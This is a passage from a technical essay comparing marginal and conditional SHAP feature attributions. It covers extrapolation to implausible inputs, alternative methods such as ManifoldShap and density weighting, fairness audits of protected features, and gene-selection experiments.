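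In their example, we can think of the features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and the outcome as death. Severe cases get more intensive treatment, so intensively treated patients die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. A decision tree learned this pattern exactly. Conditional SHAP gave both features positive global values, but marginal SHAP gave treatment a negative one, as if the feature made the model less accurate.

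In a made-up example, half the patients have a severe case. Intensive treatment is given to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The risk of death starts at 30%, rises by 50 percentage points for a severe case, and falls by 10 points with intensive treatment. Of the intensively treated patients, 65% die, compared with 35% of the others.

| Method | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
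| Marginal SHAP | 0.105 | −0.015 | 0.090 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.090 |

Frye and colleagues blame the negative value on spliced rows that are rare in the data, such as a mild case with intensive treatment that ends in death. But the model in the made-up example is additive, so splicing can't distort its individual attributions. Marginal SHAP correctly shows that intensive treatment lowers a patient's predicted risk by 5 points compared with the average. The global value is negative because most of these patients die, so lowering their predicted risk usually moves the prediction away from the actual outcome. Yet the model would be slightly less accurate without the treatment feature, so marginal values can't be read as shares of accuracy, even for a model that extrapolates perfectly.

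The same thing happened with real data. A neural network used eight features, including four weights and three lengths, to classify abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. Marginal SHAP gave one feature a large negative global value. Here, the network's behaviour on impossible combinations of measurements may also have contributed.

### How models extrapolate

A model's output for an impossible row depends on how it extrapolates to inputs unlike its training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies this for permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error increases. Like SHAP, this method creates spliced rows. For example, if a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

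In one simulation, the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 rows each. Near the training data, the predictions depended on x₁ alone. But hardly any rows have a high x₁ and a low x₂, so for such an input, some trees use the average outcome of rows where both features are high, and others use rows where both are low. The forest's prediction lies in between and changes with x₂.

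Neural networks trained on similar data instead gave predictions that differed greatly from one network to the next on inputs away from the data. A linear model has neither problem here because it applies the same coefficients everywhere.

A larger simulation had ten features, two of them with a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models ranked all ten correctly, and the forests and networks did too when the pair was uncorrelated. More data reduced the error, but some remained for strongly correlated features even with 5,000 rows.

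Images are a harder case because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other. Frye and colleagues explained a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. A spliced image combines pixels from two digits and often looks like neither. The network made sensible predictions for such images only when nearly all the pixels came from the original digit. The marginal attributions therefore depended mainly on very large sets of known pixels and were spread thinly over the image, while the conditional attributions followed the pen strokes.

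### Features computed from other features

Some impossible inputs arise because people build features from other features. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model with two independent, normally distributed features, X₁ and X₂, and an engineered feature X₃ = X₁·X₂. To compute v({1, 2}), marginal SHAP keeps x₁ and x₂ and takes x₃ from another row. The third value is then almost certainly not the product of the first two, and the training data contains no row like it.

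A user couldn't tell from a table of correlations that X₃ is completely determined by the other two features, because all three pairs have a correlation of zero.

We assume that X₁ and X₂ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The three models below all output 6 for the case (2, 3, 6), and their outputs also match on every other real row.

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ (marginal SHAP) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
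| x₁x₂ (marginal SHAP) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3x₃ − 2x₁x₂ (marginal SHAP) | −6 | −6 | 18 |
| Any of the three (conditional SHAP) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first two marginal explanations sensibly describe two different formulas. The third also describes its formula correctly, but most people would find it a strange explanation of why the output is 6.

When the constraint comes from data preparation, a simple remedy is to treat the calculation of x₃ as part of the model. SHAP then replaces only x₁ and x₂, and the program recalculates x₃ each time. In all three models, x₁ and x₂ each get an attribution of 3, and because X₁ and X₂ are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. This doesn't help when the dependence exists in the world, as it does between the weights and lengths of abalone.

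Kumar and colleagues don't recommend conditional SHAP as a replacement. They call the choice a catch-22, because conditional SHAP is hard to estimate and its attributions depend on which redundant features the user includes.

### A fact about the model

Defenders of marginal SHAP can accept these results and still reject the objection. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a program's inputs from the real attributes they represent, so they consider an unrealistic row a legitimate experiment. If the meeting-room model outputs 5 when the lamp is on and the switch is off, that output is a fact about the model, even if no such room exists.

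Knowing how a model responds to impossible inputs could be useful for debugging. A sensor may break or someone may type a wrong value, giving the model a combination of inputs that was missing from its training data. With c = 4, a faulty switch sensor could change the output from 1 to 5. Conditional SHAP can't reveal this risk because it gives the same explanation for c = 4 as for c = 0.

Marginal SHAP values do change with c, but a developer who sees −1 for the switch can't tell what is wrong, because the number averages outputs for possible and impossible rows. Listing the spliced rows with the most extreme outputs would be more informative. Frye and colleagues object that this averaging isn't a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs, especially for neural networks, which can give erratic outputs outside their training data. A person who asks why the model predicts that this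 room is in use probably doesn't want an answer that depends on a room that can't exist.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who defend marginal SHAP for explaining a particular model, acknowledge the problem of unrealistic inputs. They suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that changing one factor alone doesn't create an impossible case. In the meeting room example, a single factor, "light on", would replace the lamp and the switch. Such factors are harder to find in most data, and the explanation is useful only if readers understand the factors.

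### Discarding implausible rows

The method of Taufiq and colleagues, which discards spliced rows outside the data, came up in connection with the unread switch. They call it ManifoldShap, and its value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

Here Z is the region of plausible inputs, and the base value becomes the average output within it.

The user has to choose Z. Taufiq and colleagues suggest three ways:

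- include every input whose probability density is above a threshold
- take the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%
- train a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificially altered ones

Changes to the model outside Z then have no effect on the attributions. In the meeting room, the lamp and the switch each get 1/4 for every value of c. ManifoldShap therefore removes the effect of the arbitrary c, but it still credits the switch when the model doesn't use it. A larger Z brings the results closer to marginal SHAP and makes them more sensitive to odd behaviour at the edges of the data.

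Taufiq and colleagues tested the trade-off on a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, two features with a correlation of 0.85. ManifoldShap wrongly gave x₂ the larger attribution in 4% of cases, compared with over 30% for conditional SHAP and none for marginal SHAP. They then added 5·x₂ to the output, but only outside a region that contains about 99.9% of the data. Marginal SHAP now ranked x₂ first in more than half the cases, while ManifoldShap did so in about 10%. They treated the original model's marginal attributions as correct, but someone who wants to explain the altered model's formula could say that marginal SHAP correctly reflected the change.

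The method needs an estimate of Z but otherwise takes no more computation than marginal SHAP. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which is also when marginal SHAP creates the most impossible rows. The definition also requires the explained case to lie inside Z, which is a problem for an outlier detector because a region chosen to contain only common inputs may exclude the outliers that need explaining.

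### Weighting outputs by density

Instead of drawing a boundary, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply each output by the probability density p of the input. With a single reference input x′, their value function is

v(S) = f(z) × p(z)

where z takes the features in S from the explained case and the rest from x′. A second version averages this over many reference inputs. Impossible rows have zero density and contribute nothing, and rare ones contribute little.

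Yeh and colleagues prove that the first version is the only value function that satisfies a list of axioms about the model and the data. One axiom requires that changing the model where data are rare has only a limited effect. Conditional SHAP violates it because, if the known values are rare, the conditional average is taken entirely over rare inputs. This happens with an outlier once one of its mismatched features and one of its normal features are both known.

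A drawback of the weighting is that the attributions add up to a difference in f × p, not in f. In the meeting room, the version with many reference inputs gives the lamp and the switch 1/8 each. Their total of 1/4 is only half the difference between the prediction and the average output. Adding the same constant to every prediction can also change the attributions, which doesn't happen with marginal or conditional SHAP.

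Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample in which x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The joint density p contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f, so f × p depends only on x₂. As a result, x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets zero, even though the model uses only x₁.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the density with a classifier that learns to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones. On photographs from 50 categories, the classifier took 74 seconds to train, while the model needed for one form of conditional SHAP took 2,976 seconds. Explaining a single image then took about 1,800 seconds with either method.

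They also removed the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how quickly the model's output fell. Their method scored slightly worse than filling in pixels from a single reference image, 0.549 against 0.504 (lower is better). It scored better when they measured the fall in f × p, 0.207 against 0.27, as expected, since the method was designed to explain that quantity.

### Restricted permutations

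Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show how large the errors can become. They predicted Boston house values with a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features and performed well on test data, with an R² of 0.92. The model predicted $6,000 for a house worth $8,800, but the SHAP value for that house's property tax rate was +$448,000. One of the predictions used to calculate that SHAP value was a price of about −$1 million.

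They propose three measures of importance over a whole data set that avoid such inputs. These are not new versions of SHAP and don't explain individual predictions. The first works as follows:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution, so that each value keeps its percentile.
2. Predict one feature from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
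4. Convert the result to the original units and measure how much the model's error increases.

If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. The second measure replaces steps 2 and 3 with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features designed to preserve their correlations. The third changes each feature's value only slightly.

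Under ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large lots was the most important feature in the Boston regression, with a score of about 220. The score fell to 0.72 with the first method and 54 with the second, so the choice of restriction also matters greatly. In a simulation based on the ten-feature test of Hooker and Mentch, the first two methods came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks but were less reliable for random forests. One version of the third method was far from the correct values.

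These "correct" values measure only what a feature contributes beyond the others. In the simulation, a feature with a coefficient of 1 has an importance of 0.167 if it is independent, but only 0.033 if its correlation with another feature is 0.9. The model uses it just as much in both cases, so a low score doesn't show that a feature is unimportant to the model.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall on the explanations of a neural network and a random forest trained on the same houses. A random forest averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict a price of minus one million dollars, but a regression with interactions can. Before relying on marginal SHAP, it is therefore sensible to compare the model's predictions for spliced rows with its predictions for real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues did. This check doesn't require an estimate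 of the conditional distribution.

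## An income model and a hidden dependence on sex

The meeting-room models with different values of c gave the same outputs for every real room but different marginal explanations. Frye and colleagues produced a similar pair of models from real data. They used 13 features of about 49,000 people in the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their neural network was right for 85% of the people in the test set, compared with 76% for always predicting $50,000 or less.

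They then trained the network further to suppress its dependence on the sex column. The new network was just as accurate and gave the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of people. Its marginal SHAP value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for the two networks. An auditor who saw only the marginal values would conclude that the new network no longer depended on sex, although hardly any predictions had changed.

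There are two reasons for caution. Up to about 700 predictions did change, and if most of them were women's, the gap between the sexes may have narrowed a little. The conditional values are also estimates from the less accurate of the paper's two methods. Frye and colleagues scored the methods much as the TabPFN study did, and lower scores are better. On the census data, the method used for this comparison scored 0.0300, the other 0.0250 and marginal SHAP 0.0344.

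### How a model can do without the column

If other features determine a person's sex, a model can infer it from them and give the same outputs as a model that uses the sex column. Census data contain many features that indicate sex. For example, someone recorded as a husband is almost certainly a man. As with the lamp and the switch, marginal SHAP then gives zero attribution to the sex column in the model that doesn't use it, while conditional SHAP gives both models the same attributions.

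The clues don't have to be perfect. In a made-up example, half the people are men, and a second column matches the sex column for 98.5% of men and 98.5% of women. One model outputs 1 if the sex column says "male" and 0 otherwise. The other does the same with the second column. For a man whose two columns agree, the attributions are:

| Model | Marginal: sex | Marginal: second column | Conditional: sex | Conditional: second column |
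|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads sex | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Reads the second column | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The average output for men exceeds the average for women by 1.00 in the first model and 0.97 in the second. The conditional value for sex changes about as little, while the marginal value drops to zero. Someone could exploit this weakness of the marginal value to hide a model's dependence on a protected feature.

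### Two questions for an audit

A protected feature is one that the law restricts using as a basis for decisions, such as sex or race. An auditor may want to know whether a model uses the protected feature, or whether the model's outputs carry information about that feature. The second network in the census experiment shows that these two questions can have different answers.

A non-zero marginal SHAP attribution, if calculated exactly, proves that the model uses the feature. A zero for one person doesn't prove that the model ignores it, because effects can cancel, as they did for the lamp when c was −2. An auditor who can run the model can check more simply by changing only the sex column and seeing whether any output changes.

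Conditional SHAP comes closer to showing whether the outputs carry information about the feature, but it isn't a reliable test. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a linear model with independent features, the protected feature's attributions are all zero exactly when the predictions are independent of it. This fails when the features are dependent, and the paper gives a counterexample for both versions of SHAP.

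Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the model outputs x₁. The protected feature is the square of x₁, so people fall into two groups, with values 1 and 4. The average output is 0 in both groups, so learning someone's group doesn't change the expected output. Learning it after x₁ doesn't either, because x₁ already determines the output. Both versions therefore give the protected feature zero for everybody. Yet each person's output determines their group. A bank that approved everyone with an output above 1.5 would approve half of the group with value 4 and nobody in the other.

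Conditional SHAP can also err in the other direction. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 if two independent inputs differ, each input gets an attribution of 1/4, but you can't infer anything about either input from the output alone.

Comparing the predictions for the two groups is more direct. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding bias in neural networks, does this with the same census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, meaning one group received the favourable prediction about 56% as often as the other. The paper concludes that race affects the predictions through correlated features. This is plausible, but the ratio doesn't show which features are responsible or whether the gap is justified.

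Neither version of SHAP can establish discrimination on its own. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm in antidiscrimination law. Disparate treatment means using protected attributes or their proxies to make decisions, and disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral process has disproportionate outcomes for different groups. The model may use a proxy for sex, so a marginal value of zero for sex doesn't rule out disparate treatment. Legitimate features can also carry information about a group, so a non-zero conditional value doesn't prove disparate treatment. Sharma gives the example of credit scores, which practitioners have agreed to accept even though they differ between demographic groups.

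Even proof that a model uses the protected feature may not show that the model is unfair. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) argues that treating equivalent members of two groups alike may sometimes require using the protected feature or its proxies.

### The dispute over indirect influence

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give any credit to a feature that the model doesn't read. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, think it should. Their example is redlining, in which a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses the zip code, which reveals a great deal about race in a segregated city. Race then influences the decisions indirectly, with the zip code as its proxy.

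Adler and colleagues measure this influence by changing the data until nobody can predict race from the remaining features. Suppose two groups have average incomes of $40,000 and $60,000 with the same spread. The method adds $10,000 to every income in the first group and subtracts $10,000 from every income in the second. People keep their rank within their group, but nobody can tell their group from their income. After doing the same for the other features, the auditor runs the original model on the altered data, and the loss of accuracy measures the indirect influence of race.

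Replacing the zip code with random values would also remove its link to race, but it would destroy any other information the zip code holds about the risk of a loan. The gentler method alters one feature at a time, so combinations of features may still reveal the group, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it removes all the influence.

Merrick and Taly take the opposite view. In a simpler version of their hiring example, the system recommends every man and no woman, whatever their lifting ability. With the same applicants as before, the base value is 0.9, so the attributions for a man who lifts well must sum to 0.1. Marginal SHAP gives all of it to being male. Conditional SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so either fact predicts the recommendation. Merrick and Taly call the conditional result misleading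 from a fairness perspective, since the system discriminates by sex alone.

Kumar and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Adler and colleagues' method, call this the "indirect influence" debate. They ask whether a feature should count as an input if changing it never changes the output. One could rewrite the model without the feature, which suggests that the feature shouldn't count. But if the feature is a proxy for another that does affect the output, leaving it out hides that connection. They note that conditional SHAP fits Adler and colleagues' approach, because it gives a feature credit for helping to predict the features the model uses.

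Marginal and conditional SHAP can each understate a form of discrimination. In the redlining example, the model doesn't use race as an input, so marginal SHAP gives race a value of zero and hides its indirect influence. In the hiring example, sex is the only feature that affects the model's output, but conditional SHAP gives it only half the credit. Conditional SHAP is therefore not always the more sensitive choice for an audit, because it can understate direct discrimination.

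The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) objects that SHAP divides credit between protected attributes and their proxies in ways that mislead people about the source of discrimination. This is a fair criticism of conditional SHAP. Correlations in the data don't cause marginal SHAP to divide credit, although they can affect which features a model learns to use.

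### What a copied column does to an audit

Under conditional SHAP, adding copies of the lamp reading reduced the credit given to the original. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy can also change the credit given to an unrelated feature.

Suppose a model uses features A and B, and the data contain a third column, C, that always equals B. Let v be the value function minus the base value. If the explanation covers only A and B, the conditional attributions are

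φ(A) = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

φ(B) = ½ v(B) + ½ [v(AB) − v(A)]

If it also includes C, they become

φ(A) = ⅓ v(A) + ⅔ [v(AB) − v(B)]

φ(B) = φ(C) = ⅓ v(B) + ⅙ [v(AB) − v(A)]

The weights for A change because B and C carry the same information. A now comes before both of them in only a third of the orders, and in the other two thirds B or C has already provided that information.

In these formulas, let A be having a high income, B being male, and C a form of address that always matches the applicant's sex. Half the applicants have a high income, half are men, and income is independent of sex. The table shows the attributions for a high-income man under two approval rules.

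| Rule | Columns explained | Income | Sex | Form of address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if high income and male | Two | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| Approve if high income and male | Three | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Approve if high income or male | Two | 0.125 | 0.125 | – |
| Approve if high income or male | Three | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The model makes the same decisions whether or not an auditor includes the form of address, but the attributions change. Under the "and" rule, an auditor who leaves it out would report that sex matters as much as income, while one who includes it would report that income matters two and a half times as much as sex. Adding the attributions for sex and form of address doesn't resolve the disagreement, because they total 0.333 instead of 0.375. Under the "or" rule, the total rises from 0.125 to 0.167.

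Income keeps its credit only if v(A) + v(B) = v(AB), meaning each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is known. Marginal SHAP avoids this problem as long as the model never uses the copy.

Treating sex and the form of address as one group restores the original attributions. Kumar and colleagues also mention asymmetric Shapley values, which give the form of address zero credit if the user declares it an effect of sex. They say the other features then keep the same credit, but this requires the form of address to come after income too. If the user specifies only that sex comes before the form of address, three orders of the features remain, and under the "and" rule income still gets 0.417 and sex 0.333.

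Audits can also disagree because a developer has retrained the model. Caraker and colleagues consider an audit that checks whether a proxy, such as zip code, ranks above a correlated feature, such as income. If the two are about equally important, each ranks higher in half the training runs, so the audit's result is effectively random. It is unclear how close in importance they must be for this to happen. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the ranking flips 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another. Unlike the problem with the copied column, this one also affects marginal SHAP. The disagreement may also reflect a real difference between the models, since each audit examines a different one.

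### Testing groups and proxies directly

Some recent work therefore examines the SHAP values of the unprotected features. Mougan and colleagues propose the Equal Treatment Inspector, a second model trained to predict a person's group from these values. If it does better than chance, the explanations differ between the groups.

This can reveal differences that a comparison of predictions would miss. Suppose a model adds two features. In one group the first feature averages 2 and the second averages −2, and in the other group the averages are reversed. The totals can have the same distribution in both groups, even though each feature on average raises the total in one group and lowers it in the other. On US income data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that the inspector distinguished racial groups better than a similar test based on predictions alone,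 and that education contributed strongly.

But the inspector would also succeed if the model treated equally educated people alike and the groups differed in education. It detects that a model uses features whose values differ between groups, so avoiding detection requires a model to meet a much stricter standard than most people mean by equal treatment.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) tests whether a chosen fairness criterion holds and uses Shapley values to attribute any disparity, rather than individual predictions, to specific features.

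Other tests start from the data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a draft Colorado insurance regulation that uses one regression to relate the outcome to traditional underwriting factors, non-traditional variables and race or ethnicity. Another approach is to predict the protected attribute from the additional variables. If the predictions are accurate, those variables could serve as proxies, but the paper points out that this test doesn't measure how much a particular pricing model uses them as proxies.

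Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test for single features that finds the value or range of values most strongly associated with one group. An average over all values can miss one that is rare but informative. For example, few applicants attended a women's college, but having attended one is strong evidence of an applicant's sex.

The threshold depends on the size of the group. A test could require that 95% of the people with some value belong to the group. For a group that is half the population, the value would then have to be 19 times as common among members as among others. For a group that is 3% of the population, it would have to be about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio and lets the percentage vary. With a ratio of 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one.

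Lenders usually remove a feature that fails such a test. Sharma instead uses the other features to adjust its values until it no longer strongly predicts a person's group, which keeps some of its predictive power. However, the test checks only one feature at a time. In the census data, each column could pass while several together still revealed a person's sex.

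## Loan refusals and gene rankings as two different purposes

An auditor may ask which columns a model uses or what its outputs reveal, and a different version of SHAP better suits each question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues generalize this. People who want to know how a particular model behaves need explanations that are "true to the model", which marginal SHAP provides, while conditional SHAP is better for people who use a model to learn about the world and need explanations that are "true to the data". On this view, having two versions isn't the flaw in Shapley values that Kumar and colleagues take it to be.

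Lundberg and Lee, two of the authors, had offered the marginal calculation in 2017 as an approximation to the conditional one. By 2020 they were defending it as the right answer to a different question. They kept this position in 2022, when Chen and colleagues recommended marginal SHAP for understanding a model's "functional form" and conditional SHAP for its "informational dependencies".

The 2020 paper supports the rule with two experiments, one for each purpose.

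### Lowering a predicted risk of default

The first experiment uses data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The data include details about each applicant, such as age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested, and the loan's outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default. They had in mind applicants who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change.

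For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, set the first one to its average, then the second, and so on for up to ten features. After each step they recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell far more when the ranking came from marginal SHAP than when it came from conditional SHAP. They attribute this to conditional SHAP giving some of the credit to features that the model hardly uses, since changing those has little effect.

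Marginal SHAP was almost certain to do best in this experiment. On the log-odds scale, the marginal attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the prediction falls when feature i is set to its average and the other features stay fixed. Changing features in the order of these attributions therefore gives the largest available fall at every step, so no other ranking can do better. The experiment shows how much worse the conditional ranking does on this criterion, but not whether the criterion is a good one.

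The criterion assumes that applicants can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Often they can't. In a made-up example, a model uses the monthly instalment, the amount of the loan and the applicant's income, all standardised:

log odds = 2 × instalment − 1 × amount − 1.2 × income

Instalment and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9, and income is independent of both. An applicant's instalment and loan amount are each one standard deviation above average, and their income is one standard deviation below average. Marginal SHAP attributes +2 to the instalment, −1 to the amount and +1.2 to income. Conditional SHAP attributes +0.65, +0.35 and +1.2. Marginal SHAP therefore ranks the instalment first, while conditional SHAP ranks income first.

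| First change | Fall in log odds if nothing else changes | Fall if amount and instalment change together |
|---|---|---|
| Instalment to average (marginal ranking) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Income to average (conditional ranking) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The marginal ranking does much better on the experiment's measure. But if the applicant can get a smaller instalment only by borrowing less, the conditional ranking is the better guide. This is partly luck, since the marginal ranking would be the better guide if income were worth 0.9 instead of 1.2. Neither version accounts for the fact that a smaller instalment requires a smaller loan. Accounting for it would require causal knowledge, as causal Shapley values do.

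Some features, such as age, can't be changed, yet the experiment counts setting an applicant's age to the average as a way of reducing the risk. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper makes, namely that marginal SHAP identifies the fields on the form that most raised an applicant's score. Those fields reasonably explain why the applicant was refused, but they don't always show what the applicant should do next.

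### Finding 40 genes among 1,000

In the second experiment, the model is only a tool for learning about genes. Cancer biologists often measure the activity of many genes in patient samples, test how the samples respond to a drug, and fit a model to find the genes that matter. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding random noise, so they knew which genes affected the response.

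They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their SHAP values. A random ranking would have, on average, four true genes in its first 100 places. The marginal and conditional SHAP rankings both did better, and the conditional ranking contained more true genes than the marginal one at every position in the list.

If several genes carry nearly the same information, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, even if a dropped gene is the one that affects the response. Marginal SHAP gives every dropped gene an attribution of exactly zero, so they all tie below the selected genes in its ranking.

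Suppose the model uses gene A with a coefficient of 1 and has dropped gene B, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The formula for two correlated features gives B a conditional attribution of 0.45 times its value. On average, this is about 70% as large as A's attribution, so B moves from a tie at zero with the other unused genes to a rank not far behind A.

But B gets this credit whether it affects the response or merely tends to be active when A is. Conditional SHAP therefore moves some genes that have no effect up the ranking along with the true genes. In this experiment the gain outweighed the loss, but it might not if each true gene were closely correlated with many genes that have no effect.

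### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Biologists more often use an elastic net for this task. A Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and an elastic net also penalises the sum of their squares. If two genes have identical values, the coefficients (2, 0) and (1, 1) give the same predictions and the same absolute sum. Their sums of squares are 4 and 2, so the elastic net divides the weight equally between the two genes.

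When Chen, Janizek and colleagues repeated the experiment with an elastic net, marginal SHAP recovered more true genes than it had with the Lasso. They describe the result as similar to that of conditional SHAP on the Lasso. Estimating the quantities needed for conditional SHAP took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

This weakens the rule that the experiment was meant to illustrate. To learn about the data, one can share credit among correlated features either in the explanation or in the model, and marginal SHAP works well enough if the model already shares it. According to the paper, elastic nets became popular in this field because biologists read the coefficients directly. The choice between the two versions of SHAP matters more when someone has to explain an existing model, such as a Lasso that refused a loan applicant, because fitting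 a different model wouldn't explain the refusal.

The simulated response was also a plain sum, which suits a linear model. With real patients, the relationship may be more complicated, and nobody has a list of the true genes. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (*How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, 2026) studied 845 people with colorectal cancer. They predicted survival without relapse from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5.

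Their best model scored 0.754, and 0.731 without the genetic features. This small drop may understate the genes' importance, because advanced tumours tend to have different gene activity, so tumour stage can provide much of the same information. Conditional Shapley values attributed 0.130 of the model's 0.254 improvement over guessing to the genes and 0.091 to tumour stage. When the calculation counted only orders in which the genes come before the stage they influence, these became 0.173 and 0.062. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose conditional values partly because marginal ones are a poor substitute for them in sparse models such as the Lasso, which are common in genetics. They also warn against reading either division as a causal effect without further assumptions.

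### Retraining a model on every set of features

Training models with and without a feature is a more direct way to find out what it contributes to prediction. Frye and colleagues did this for every possible set of features in a survey of drug use. The models predicted whether a person had ever taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no features that recorded whether the person had taken other drugs, such as ecstasy or magic mushrooms. A random forest was right for 82% of people in the test set, compared with about 57% for always giving the more common answer.

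Because the data had only ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues had enough exact matches to compute conditional SHAP without modelling the distribution. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of features and used its accuracy as v(S). A feature's resulting Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from giving the learning algorithm that feature. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data, even though the original forest was never retrained.

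The reason is a basic rule of probability. Suppose a model is ideal, in the sense that it outputs the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features. The conditional value function is then

v(S) = Σ p(absent | known) × p(outcome | known, absent) = p(outcome | known)

The result no longer depends on the model. It is the probability of the outcome given the known features, which an ideal model trained on those features alone would also predict.

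In a made-up example with two features, 90% of people who have taken both mushrooms and ecstasy have taken LSD, as have 60% of those who have taken mushrooms but not ecstasy. Of the mushroom users, 70% have taken ecstasy, compared with 40% of the whole population. If only mushroom use is known, conditional SHAP gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, which is the rate of LSD use among mushroom users. Marginal SHAP gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is an accurate average of the model's outputs but not the rate among mushroom users.

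This is the best argument for calling conditional SHAP "true to the data", but the phrase has limits because the derivation requires an ideal model. If a model outputs 43% for everybody, conditional SHAP gives all ten drugs zero attribution, however well they predict LSD use. Conditional SHAP always explains the model's output, so we can use it to learn about the data only to the extent that the model has learned about them.

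Retraining isn't a perfect standard either. It matches conditional SHAP exactly if every retrained model is ideal, but a type of model that works well with all the features may be wrong for some of the smaller sets. In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, one variable had a quadratic effect. Models of the same form retrained on fewer variables handled this effect incorrectly, while conditional averages of the full model handled it correctly.

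### Predictive, redundant or causal

Attributions that are "true to the data" don't show which genes to target with a drug. Their derivation contains only probabilities of outcomes given observed features, and these don't determine what would happen if someone changed a feature. The phrase could easily suggest otherwise, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues encourage that reading when they describe the goal of their second experiment as finding a natural mechanism.

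In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) give an example in which a gene can help predict a drug response without directly influencing it. Suppose gene 1 influences gene 2, gene 2 influences gene 3, and only gene 3 directly influences the response. Each step copies the previous value and adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The table shows how much each gene reduces the variance of the prediction error, depending on the order in which the genes become known.

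| Order | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over the six orders (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once gene 3 is known, genes 1 and 2 add no information about the response. A laboratory that wants a cheap test should measure gene 3 alone, but the Shapley values don't show this, because they give genes 1 and 2 positive credit. For someone looking for a drug target, however, even the redundant gene 1 could be a good place to intervene, because all three genes cause the response.

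Zheng and Raskutti are interested in the first purpose, so they replace the average with the minimum, which means a feature that adds nothing in at least one order counts as redundant. In simulations with 20 features and four kinds of outcome, their method selected the right features more accurately than the Lasso and two other selection methods. One of those two matched its accuracy for three of the four outcomes when run repeatedly on subsamples, but then took much longer.

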